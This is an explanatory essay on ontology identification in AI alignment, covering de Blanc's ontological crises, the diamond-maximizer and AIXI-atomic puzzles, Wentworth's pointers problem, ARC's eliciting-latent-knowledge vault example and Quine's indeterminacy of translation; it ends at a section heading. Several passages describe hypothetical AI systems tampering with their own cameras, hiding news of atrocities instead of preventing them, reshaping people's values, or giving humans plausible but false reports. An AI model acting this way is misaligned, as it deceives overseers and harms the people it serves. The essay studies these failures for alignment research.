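# Why ontology identification for AI needs an account of how agents divide the world into concepts

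## What ontology identification asks and why concepts enter into it

Ontology identification is the task of finding what in an AI system's internal representations corresponds to the things people care about. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. People state their goals in terms of things such as strawberries, diamonds, and the happiness of other people. An AI system plans with its own representations, most of which it learned from data, and these need not resemble human ideas.

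In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for the variables and relations that make up an agent's model of the world, so an ontology in this sense belongs to an agent. *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing*, a section of a 2023 AI textbook, states that intelligent agents divide the world into individuals in order to understand it, and that the world does not come already divided. Some alignment researchers go further and hold that solving ontology identification requires first explaining why minds divide their models into separate concepts at all. That view depends on a chain of seven claims, some of which are much less certain than others.

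### The vocabulary, with a strawberry

Suppose a camera points at a kitchen table and an agent, which could be a person or a program, receives the image. The colour of each pixel is an *observable*, a variable whose value the agent receives as data. Whether there is a strawberry on the table is a *latent variable*, which the agent infers from the pixels rather than receiving directly. The agent's *world model* is whatever inside it lets it predict the next image, or what will happen if it reaches for the strawberry.

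Suppose the image is divided into left and right halves, and the table has a strawberry on it half the time. When the strawberry is there, each half of the image looks red with probability 0.9. When it is absent, each half looks red with probability 0.1, perhaps because of a napkin. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of a model like this. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each node to any node that depends on it, and each node has the probabilities of its values given the nodes that point to it. This net has three nodes and two arrows, one from the strawberry to each half of the image.

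*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values, so a fair coin has one bit. The strawberry variable also starts at one bit. If both halves turn out red, the probability of a strawberry rises to about 0.99 and the variable's entropy falls to about 0.1 bits. Seeing one red half also raises the chance that the other is red from 0.5 to 0.82. But once the agent knows whether there is a strawberry, seeing one half gives it no further information about the other, because this latent variable accounts for all the dependence between them.

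An agent could make the same predictions about the camera's images as the Bayes net without a strawberry in its model. It could store a table with four rows: both halves are red 41% of the time, only the left 9%, only the right 9%, and neither 41%. A description of the agent's inputs and outputs alone (a *black-box description*) therefore can't show whether the agent contains the table or the Bayes net.

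The last term is *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible state of affairs a number; the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. A utility function can reward red pixels, which are observables, or a strawberry on the table, which is latent. Both usually lead to similar actions, but if the agent discovers that it can tape a photograph of a strawberry over the lens, only the first gives it a reason to do so.

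### How the problem developed

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described a single agent that changes its mind about what the world consists of. Its programmers write a utility function over the states of its first ontology, so when it adopts a better ontology, the old goal may no longer mean anything. In De Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not basic and may not appear in the model at all.

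De Blanc also proposed a repair, which maps the states of the new ontology to states of the old one and scores each new state by the utility of the old state or states it maps to. To test a map, the method translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the direct prediction. The best map makes the two predictions agree as closely as possible, in both directions, and also makes the models agree about sense data. De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believed the corridor had four locations, then learned that it had five. The best of ten computer searches mapped the new right-hand end to the old one, as common sense would, and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle locations.

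The corridor example succeeds on a very small scale, but it depends on both models being lists of states, which de Blanc wrote by hand. A learned model may not come with such a list.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond has a precise physical definition, so any remaining difficulty could not come from the vagueness of human values. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, then considered an AI trying to help a human whose values are defined over the latent variables of a human world model, which differs from the AI's. The *pointers problem* is to say what those latent variables correspond to, in the world or in the AI's model, and what "correspond" means. A review attached to the essay judged the question important but not very new, and noted how close it is to de Blanc's.

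Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), approached the problem from machine learning. They wanted to train a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that do not show up on camera. They used "ontology identification" more narrowly than most writers do, for the special case in which the AI reasons with something like a Bayes net and the hard part is matching that net to a human one. They said they did not know how much this mattered, and estimated it at 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

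The demand for an account of concepts themselves is clearest in *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition*, a short LessWrong post published on 14 December 2025 by Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics. Daniel C objects that the usual mathematical tools, including Bayes nets, start from a given set of variables, when the variables are what needs explaining. For example, these tools don't explain why people have a concept of a strawberry and a concept of a table, but none for half a strawberry plus half a table. Daniel C proposes looking for the parts that several world models share when they are compressed together.

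### The argument in seven steps

With the premises that the earlier writers supply, the argument runs as follows.

1. People want real things to be a certain way, and are not satisfied if things merely look that way.
2. Those things are latent variables in human world models.
3. An AI plans over its own representations.
4. So if the AI is to pursue what people want, there must be a correspondence between its representations and the human latent variables.
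5. A correspondence needs units on both sides, something here to match with something there.
6. Predictive success alone gives no reason to expect a world model to have such units, or to expect that they match ours.
7. Imposing our own units on the AI's model fails once the AI learns things we do not know.

If all seven steps hold, researchers have to work out how world models divide into concepts before they can match one model's concepts to another's. The steps are different kinds of claims, and different evidence bears on them.

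| Claim | Kind | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People want real things | Conceptual | Thought experiments in which an AI controls its own sensors |
| 2. The things are latent variables | Conceptual, but whether human minds store them as separate units is empirical | Experiments on how people divide the world into things and kinds |
| 3. AIs plan over their own representations | Empirical | Studies of the inside of trained networks |
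| 4. There must be a correspondence | Conceptual | Theorems on translation between two agents' concepts; the behaviour of AI systems that people instruct in ordinary words |
| 5. A correspondence needs units | Conceptual | The same theorems; searches for units of meaning inside a network |
| 6. Prediction gives no reason for units, or for a match | Conceptual; whether trained systems have matching units anyway is empirical | Proofs about what data can settle; comparisons of networks with each other and with people |
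| 7. Imposed units fail | Largely an empirical forecast | Cases in which people or machines learn something that upsets their old concepts |

It is hard to dispute that goals concern the world rather than an agent's inputs. De Blanc considers defining an agent's goal purely over its inputs, which never go out of date, but rejects the idea because any reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the environment, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Wentworth points out that people care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and about someone who went missing ten years ago and whose fate they may never learn. No data that reaches them settles whether they got what they wanted. But a latent variable can fail to refer to anything. If a person sincerely wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, an AI will find nothing in the world to match the word "ghost" with. Matching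 people's concepts to things in the world will therefore, at best, cover some of what they value.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, questions whether a correspondence is needed at all, suggesting that people may only need grounds to expect an AI's policy to turn out well. For example, people talk about depression as one hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI with the psychologists' model has no single variable for depression, and there may be no good translation. A patient can still trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are more than their own. In Demski's view, people need to believe, by their own standards, that the AI's estimates track the thing they care about. This weakens the requirement in the fourth step but does not remove it, because someone still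 needs a reason to believe that the estimates track the right thing. A good-looking camera image is a poor reason to believe this when the AI's plans are too complicated to follow.

The claim about units is too strong as it stands. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human model with one variable for where a diamond is, and an AI model with a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The AI model has no variable for the diamond's location, but a short program can compute the location by checking every point. The AI model needs variables that carry the information in a form that some function can read. The four-row table of red and not-red halves doesn't meet even this requirement, because it contains only images. Any function applied to it can only return what a person would conclude from the image, and a photograph over the lens will lead both the person and the function to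 the wrong answer.

Most of the disagreement is about the sixth step, particularly the word "alone". Taken literally, the step is correct, as the table shows. Even when an agent is looking for a latent variable, the images don't determine the right one. With only two halves, a latent variable that copies the left half exactly and agrees with the right half 82% of the time fits the images as well as the strawberry does.

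However, real agents have limited memory and time. If the image is divided into twenty patches, the full table has more than a million rows, while a Bayes net with a strawberry variable at the top needs only 41 numbers. Demski lists shorter descriptions and faster computation among the reasons to prefer a model with latent variables, provided it fits the data at least as well. He guesses that evolution applied similar criteria to brains. So agents may have a good reason to use units that does not come from prediction.

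Whether those units match ours is a separate question. The main rival to the sixth step is Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that most human concepts summarise the information about one chunk of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same concepts. If that is true, an AI will probably have a strawberry concept much like ours, and the argument is much weaker. The theory behind the hypothesis is unfinished. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, finds big gaps in the work on it and too few precisely worked examples.

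Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which parts of an AI's thinking match no abstraction a person would recognise. They consider the more common story, in which an AI discovers new physics and leaves human categories behind, useful but unlikely. In 2021 they considered it an open question whether large language models thought mostly in human concepts. If they are right about messy mismatches, imposed units could fail well before any AI knows more than people do. But new knowledge does not always break an old concept. People kept talking about water after they learned that it was H₂O, and a theory of concepts ought to explain why that change was harmless when others are not.

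### Three questions that look like one

Whether an AI has a concept, whether people can find it, and whether the AI will act on it are separate questions, though discussions of ontology identification often conflate them. An AI has the concept of a strawberry if something in its world model tracks strawberries, including those the camera misses. The concept could be so scattered across the network that nobody can locate it. Researchers could also locate it exactly in a system that ignores strawberries when it plans. Similarly, an alien could talk with us for long enough to understand human happiness as well as any human does and still not care about it.

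Fluent talk alone does not settle any of this, because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a model may use words to report what it believes or to predict what a human would say, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. For a similar reason, Demski separates the mismatch between ontologies from the incentives an AI faces once it has the right concepts. For example, an AI told to maximise human values while still unsure what they are might do well by changing those values into something easier to satisfy.

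The seven steps mainly concern whether the concept exists and whether anyone can find it. An AI could meet all their requirements, with a strawberry concept that its designers have located and checked, and still tape the photograph over the lens.

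## Thought experiments about giving an AI a goal stated in human concepts

The conceptual steps of the argument come mostly from thought experiments. Three have shaped the discussion: an agent told to make diamonds, a person who cares about ghosts and about victims they will never hear of, and a vault whose cameras keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. In each case, an obvious way of giving an AI a goal ties the goal to the wrong thing.

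### Diamonds in a quantum world

Yudkowsky defines the diamond goal exactly. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, with any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it shares electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path, as in relativity. In the simplest version, the agent runs on a computer that the rest of the world cannot affect, and it never meets another agent like itself. These assumptions remove most other known difficulties and leave the problem of making the goal refer to diamonds.

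Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the website where Yudkowsky published the puzzle, describes an attempt to design such an agent. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its sense data. AIXI treats these programs as black boxes. A program that predicts the webcam's images well may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program. AIXI could instead maximise pictures of diamonds, but it would do this best by seizing control of its own webcam.

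So the programmers take away the black boxes, in a variant that the article names AIXI-atomic.

1. They restrict the agent to hypotheses that are universes of classical atoms, roughly as physicists pictured them in 1900. Each atom is a record with a type number (carbon is 6) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to.
2. They write the goal as a count of type-6 records whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 records. This function works on any future the agent can imagine.
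3. They add a rule that turns simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into predicted sense data.
4. The agent's experiments then give results that fit nuclei and quantum fields. None of its hypotheses represents such a world directly.
5. The simplest hypothesis left is a universe of classical atoms that contains an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives.
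6. The agent now tries to increase the number of type-6 records in that outer universe. Diamonds in our world are only patterns inside the supposed simulation, so they count for nothing.

The goal stops referring to anything at the fifth step, but no error message appears, because the function still returns a number for every hypothesis. Those numbers no longer have anything to do with diamonds. Arbital points out that an agent that assigns zero probability to worlds made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such worlds and doesn't care what happens in them.

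A person in the same position would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and carry on. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding*. Rebinding involves choices as well as discoveries. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an agent that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing "any number of neutrons", but a programmer in 1900 could not have known to add those words. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some parts of a human mind and lack others.

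New physics is also the least common cause of the problem. A realistic agent would switch between levels of description, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found anything beneath quarks, and a goal defined in terms of the old representation would fail then too. Having the agent ask its programmers for help may not avoid this, because it also needs to identify the programmers in its new model, and its instructions may describe them as made of carbon atoms.

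The article's main suggestion is to restrict the agent to hypotheses in a richer language, with objects, causes and categories, in the hope that the best model of the world will already contain a category for diamond. A separate program would search the model for something that fits a description, such as units bonded to four similar units, and repeat the search after each update. This works only if good models in that language divide the world in a way that includes diamonds, which is why the puzzle leads people to ask for a theory of concepts.

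A commenter on the article objects that the whole difficulty comes from using diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the goal by hand in terms of a hand-made model, an approach that, the commenter says, everyone agrees is hopeless for human values. The commenter argues that an AI would more likely learn what "programmer" or "diamond" means from experience, and that whatever process taught it the word under the old physics could teach it the word again under the new physics. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same objection independently.

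This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic, which has a problem only because its programmers permanently restricted it to one kind of hypothesis. A learner that could revise its physics would not need the giant computer. The case still supports a more modest point, that a precise definition fixes a goal only relative to the ontology it is written in, so something has to determine what happens to the goal when the ontology changes. If the AI learned the concept, the learning process determines this. The diamond case gives no evidence about whether learning would do it well or badly.

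### Carrying a goal into a new model

In 2011, de Blanc published a candidate formula for rebinding that covers a small class of models, so Arbital's later statement that nobody has one is slightly too strong. Unlike AIXI-atomic, his agent abandons its old ontology.

De Blanc's models have a finite list of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. When an agent replaces an old model with a new one, De Blanc looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ in the other direction. The agent's utility for a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

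Translated and direct forecasts should agree as closely as possible, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣψ close to T₀ˣ. For the sense readings, A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀. De Blanc measures each gap with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of p log(p/q) over outcomes, where p is the direct forecast and q the translated one. The divergence is zero when the two forecasts agree. The method picks the maps φ and ψ that minimize the total divergence.

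The places in both models of de Blanc's corridor are numbered from the left. The best map sends new places 1, 2, 4 and 5 to old places 1, 2, 3 and 4, and splits new place 3 about evenly between old places 2 and 3. If the agent steps right from new place 4, the new model puts it at new place 5. In the route through the old model, new place 4 maps to old place 3, a step right leads to old place 4, and old place 4 maps back to new place 5. Both routes end at the same place, so the penalty is zero.

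Suppose the agent starts from new place 3. The direct forecast is new place 4. The translation starts at old 2 or old 3, and a step right leads to old 3 or old 4. Old 4 translates to new 5, while old 3 translates to new 4 with probability 0.72 and to new 3 with probability 0.28. The correct answer, new 4, therefore gets a probability of only about 0.36, and the penalty is log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. No pair of maps can avoid every loss of this kind, because a step to the right can lead to four different places in the new model but only three in the old. The loss doesn't harm this agent's goal, because the right-hand end maps cleanly and the errors are all in the middle.

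The method preserves other goals less well. In a post about it, Colthurst (2013) imagines an agent that prefers to be as far along a line as possible. The agent used to distinguish ten positions and now distinguishes a hundred. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, the new utility is a staircase, and the agent gains nothing by moving within a step. A commenter replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic, which can smooth the steps. In the corridor example, the smoothing is only partial. If the four old places had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's map gives the five new places 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. No step is flat, but the middle moves are worth half as much as the outer ones, a difference the agent never had a reason to want.

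Colthurst proposes choosing, from the new utility functions whose averages match the old values, the one that does best by a further standard such as smoothness, symmetry or simplicity. Someone has to supply that standard, because the old goal doesn't settle every new case. If a robot that is cautious about one resource discovers a second, nothing in its old goal determines whether to be cautious about that too. Colthurst also doubts that anyone needs to construct the map, because the evidence that leads an agent to change its ontology often supplies one. Special relativity, for example, set a limit on relative velocities and also explained how to combine them.

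De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It becomes intractable for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different sizes, or an agent whose sensors are replaced. The search can also settle on a poor map. The method is further limited because he requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not the labels on their states. Suppose the old model has one state for a real strawberry and another for a plastic copy, and the two states look alike and respond alike to every action the agent can take. Exchanging them leaves the structure unchanged, so the method can't determine which new state should inherit the real strawberry's value.

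### Ghosts and hidden killings

That last limit matters because people care about differences they can't observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI concludes that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

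Suppose the person thinks there is a 1% chance that killings are under way in some region, and a 90% chance that the press would report them if they were. The person's estimate rises to nearly 100% if there is a report and falls to about 0.1% if there is none. An AI that scores worlds by this estimate gets the same reward for preventing the report as for preventing the killings, and preventing the report may be much easier.

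The person could protect themselves by remembering that the AI controls the news, so they can infer little from silence. Wentworth considers such a remedy, in which the AI describes its possible actions and the person ranks those instead of the pictures. This would work for someone with an accurate world model and unlimited time to think. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, and their models may not include some actions at all, just as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering.

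If a latent variable in a person's utility function refers to nothing, as with the ghosts, the function may have no true value for an AI to aim at in place of the person's estimate. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma, because an AI that adopts the person's model will predict the world badly, while a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

Wentworth doesn't think the dilemma always arises. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different world model could notice and use that pattern. So some latent variables seem to refer to something any competent observer could find, though philosophers dispute what fixes reference in general. Wentworth wants an account of when this happens and what the variable then refers to.

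An AI can't fill the gap by watching what people do, even if they never make mistakes. Suppose a person's utility function is u + cS, where u covers everything their actions can affect, S is the happiness of a stranger their actions will never affect, and c is a weight. The expected utility of an action a is then E[u | a] + cE[S]. The second term is the same for every action, so the person makes the same choices whether c is positive, zero or negative. But an AI may be able to affect the stranger, and then the sign of c matters a great deal.

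People can say that they care about strangers, and an AI could learn from that, but it would have to assume that they mean what they say, which their choices alone can't establish. The argument also treats the stranger's happiness as a separate term in a sum. If someone's feelings about strangers are connected to how they treat their neighbours, then how they treat their neighbours will give some indication of those feelings.

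Demski's clarifications of *The Pointers Problem* separate four difficulties that people tend to group under that name. The first is how to extend a person's values to situations too large for them to take in. The second is how to specify those values compactly, by pointing at the person instead of writing everything out. The third is that the evidence about someone's values may fit many different sets of values. The fourth is the mismatch between ontologies. The hidden genocide example involves the first difficulty, since nobody can inspect a whole world, and the example of the stranger's happiness involves the third. Only the ghost example is purely a mismatch between ontologies, and a theory of concepts would help most directly there.

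Demski also argues that an AI should take over a person's *prior* (their starting probabilities for how the world might be) as well as their utility function, so that running the AI makes sense by the person's own judgment. A review attached to Wentworth's essay develops this into a formal proposal. The reviewer objects that Wentworth gives the person a fixed world model, even though people learn. The reviewer proposes starting with a loose model that leaves many of its own probabilities open, and defining the goal over that model's states. Each detailed hypothesis about the world must then include a map from its states to those of the loose model, which the agent uses to apply the goal. This resembles de Blanc's construction, except that the maps are part of the hypotheses from the start, so the agent never faces an ontological crisis.

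Under the proposal, it is hard to see how an AI with the person's goals and prior could do better than the person. The reviewer answers that the AI has different means of observing and acting, which can include a computer for testing hypotheses the person could never work through. The drawback is that the loose model can never change. It has to be vague enough to fit any physics but definite enough to represent the things people value, and the reviewer doesn't explain how to find such a model.

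Wentworth's cases show that satisfying a person's values differs from satisfying the person's estimate of them, and that satisfying the values themselves has no meaning without a link between two models. They show this for an idealised person, Wentworth's simplified stand-in for a human being, who maximises expected utility over a single causal model and is cleanly separated from the world. Actual people may not have a utility function, and when they stop believing in ghosts they usually work out what to care about instead.

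### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues ask whether training could produce the link without anyone first working out how either model divides into concepts. In their example, an AI operates a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its *predictor* uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecasts they like.

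Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen in some way. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, and *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is meant to bring out this latent knowledge.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it keeps answering truthfully in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* computes the value of each human concept from the predictor's variables. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and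 the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

| Is the diamond in the vault? | Camera shows | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a screen | Diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row. The training data contains no such cases, so both make the same number of errors on it, and it gives no reason to prefer either. Adding human-labelled cases like the last row would make matters worse, because people would answer yes and training would penalise the translator for being right. Any labelling mistake in the easy cases also favours the simulator, since it reproduces the mistake.

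Training might still find the translator. The predictor has already computed what happened, so reading off the result could be the most natural way to answer. The translator needs only a function for each concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that the right correspondence between two models may be obvious once someone finds it, just as a person given the source code of our universe might suddenly recognise which part of it was the table. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

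In their "worst-case" method, one researcher proposes a training strategy, and another tries to describe a possible world in which it produces a bad reporter. A single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning on much more capable ones.

### Attempts to favour the translator

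The first group of strategies tries to improve the labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. If the operator exploits number 9 and the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, they will see nothing wrong and would label the result incorrectly, but the operator will label it correctly. However, a simulator could pass this training by imitating a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

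AI assistants might teach people that physics. But training a large network may take far fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through anything resembling science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that could also explain why they fold that way. With limited resources, people would understand only part of what the predictor had learned.

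Suppose some procedure could find the Bayes net that predicts best, and people skipped the science and adopted that net. The original problem would return, because the net might contain no variable for the diamond or the robber. A person using it could then predict videos very well but couldn't label anything except the videos. This counterexample led Christiano and colleagues to single out ontology identification as a separate problem.

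The second group leaves the labels alone and penalises features that a simulator would be likely to have.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator contains a whole human model | In a large enough predictor, translation is more complex than the human model |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's own inferences | The simulator's inferences may be cheap on the training cases |
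| Reading late stages of the prediction | The simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe can be settled before what actually happens |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the videos, which any predictor supplies | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A false but consistent story may be cheap to produce |

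In the third and least obvious counterexample, a careful thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop there and answer yes.

Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty on computing time was the most promising of the simpler ideas, because some set of training cases might be hard enough that simulation would be the slower option. None of the five ideas is guaranteed to work.

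Proposals from the wider field did no better against the worst case. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals submitted in early 2022, 32 of which won prizes. One group of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with what is happening, even when the video stays the same. A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Another group would reward answers that help a second AI with some task, but a reporter can hide useful information in its phrasing or in made-up answers to questions that nobody can check.

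In an example from a proposal about continuity, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera. This takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. The world has barely changed between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, yet the simulator's answer flips from no to yes. Training could penalise sudden flips like this, but it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change in its internal state but a large change in the world, so the translator's answers flip instead.

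Each of these results describes a way a predictor could be built that would make a given strategy fail, but none shows that trained networks are built that way. They do show that both reporters can answer easy questions correctly, so confidence in the translator has to rest on something other than those answers. Whether training tends to find the translator is an empirical question that can't be settled by constructing hypothetical predictors.

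The vault example also depends on assumptions about concepts that are easy to miss. In the main test case, the person and the AI both reason with Bayes nets, whose variables are given from the start. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what a predictor knows, but one informal sign they give that it knows a fact is that some feature of its computation reliably correlates with the fact and helps it predict. A reporter therefore needs a feature of this kind, even if it doesn't need the whole model divided into concepts.

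### Extending a concept automatically

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the ELK report, questions whether any automatic method could work from easy cases alone. It requires the method to be *safe*, meaning that its reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes. The method must also *generalise*, by correctly answering yes in at least one case outside the set that people can judge.

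Together, these requirements may be very demanding, even though they sound modest. Suppose people can judge 100 cases and the reporter adds one more. Because the reporter is safe, its yes is certainly correct, so people can add that case to the training data and run the method again on 101 cases. If each new reporter adds at least one case, the process stops only when no cases are left. The argument also assumes that at every stage someone can find a predictor whose computation contains what the next reporter needs, and it doesn't prove that the process would ever finish.

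The post treats this as puzzling but not contradictory. Some of the later cases would be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them, and the revisions would depend on what people cared about. One example in the comments is a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its mirrored body can't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring the diamond in the vault would make no difference to anyone. To extend "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly to both cases, a method would seem to need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the training data contained only factual questions.

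Commenters made two good replies. The first is that a reporter could decline to answer in ambiguous cases, and a planner could keep to plans for which the answer is a clear yes. There may be plenty of cases in which the diamond is plainly in the vault even though no person could verify it, and ELK is chiefly about those. The post anticipates this reply and answers that recognising where a concept stops applying also takes knowledge of people's values. That seems right for the mirrored dog, but doubtful for a stolen diamond behind a screen. The second reply is that finding a suitable predictor at every stage is a plausible assumption if all the cases are clear, but much less plausible if some are strange, so it is no surprise that assuming it leads to strange conclusions.

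Another commenter's shorter argument, which needs no repetition, compares two settings. The easy cases, their labels and everything else available to the method are identical in both, but the right answer to some harder question is yes in one and no in the other. A safe method has to answer no in both, so it is wrong in the setting where the answer is yes. Therefore no safe method can answer every question correctly unless something, such as an assumption about what kinds of concept people have, rules out one of the settings.

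## Arguments and proofs that predictions do not settle which concepts a model uses

Philosophers have long studied cases in which all the evidence is the same but the right answer differs. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist visiting people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, and one of the people says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" The speaker says yes to other rabbits and no to an owl.

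The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells the example with a second linguist, who runs the same tests but translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear or a foot still attached to its rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker's answers fit both translations. They would also fit a translation of "gavagai" as a brief stage in a rabbit's life.

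The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes suggests that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, but a speaker who talks about rabbit parts would also say yes if the words the linguist translates as "is the same as" mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that some translation, however odd, will always fit what the speaker says if the linguist can adjust the rest of the dictionary.

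Those adjustments matter when someone uses the word to state a goal. Suppose a person asks an AI for as many gavagai as possible. An AI that takes the word to mean rabbits will breed a lot of them. An AI that takes it to mean year-long stages of rabbits counts one rabbit that lives eight years the same as eight that live one year each, so it may keep a few rabbits in excellent health. If it also reinterprets "as many as possible" so that all the stages of one rabbit count once, it will breed rabbits like the first AI. An error about one word can therefore change what an agent does, even when a reinterpretation of the whole language would not.

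### The cosmos minus a cat

Quine (1990), in *Pursuit of Truth*, showed how to reinterpret a whole language by pairing every object with another one and reading each statement as a statement about the partners. The name "Tabitha", for example, could stand for the whole cosmos minus the cat Tabitha, and "is asleep" could apply to anything that is the cosmos minus a sleeping animal. "Tabitha is asleep" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and people still learn to say it by looking at a cat. Quine concluded that it makes no difference to a theory's predictions which objects the theory is about. It also makes no difference to an agent whose goal is to make a given sentence true. An agent that wants "Tabitha has eaten" to be true will open the same tin of cat food on both readings.

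Quine treated some differences between theories as mere differences in wording. *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) discusses an example from 1975, in which someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a statement of physics. As written, the new version contradicts the old one, but it predicts the same observations. Quine held that two formulations express the same theory if they have the same observable consequences and a systematic reinterpretation of their terms makes them logically equivalent.

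Other pairs of theories are harder to reconcile. In a case Quine took from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, one theory describes infinite space and rigid bodies, and the other describes a finite sphere in which every body shrinks as it moves away from the centre. Rulers shrink too, so no measurement can distinguish the theories. But only the finite theory has a term for the centre of space, so an agent whose goal was to put a diamond there could not restate that goal in the infinite theory.

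Adeel adds that by 1975 Quine had given up the general claim that theories of the whole world have irreconcilable rivals. Quine then claimed only that scientists might never find the reinterpretation that would reconcile two such theories.

Quine drew a much stronger conclusion from the rabbit example, that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to. Noam Chomsky objected that all science goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about tables but still leaves rival translations open.

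Ontology identification doesn't depend on who was right about this. Quine's linguist has only the speaker's observable behaviour to go on, while AI researchers can also examine the computation that produces the behaviour. This extra evidence may still not give a single answer, because rival explanations can fit the same trained network. The rabbit example by itself shows only the limits of describing a system from its behaviour alone.

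### Grue, incars and trout-turkeys

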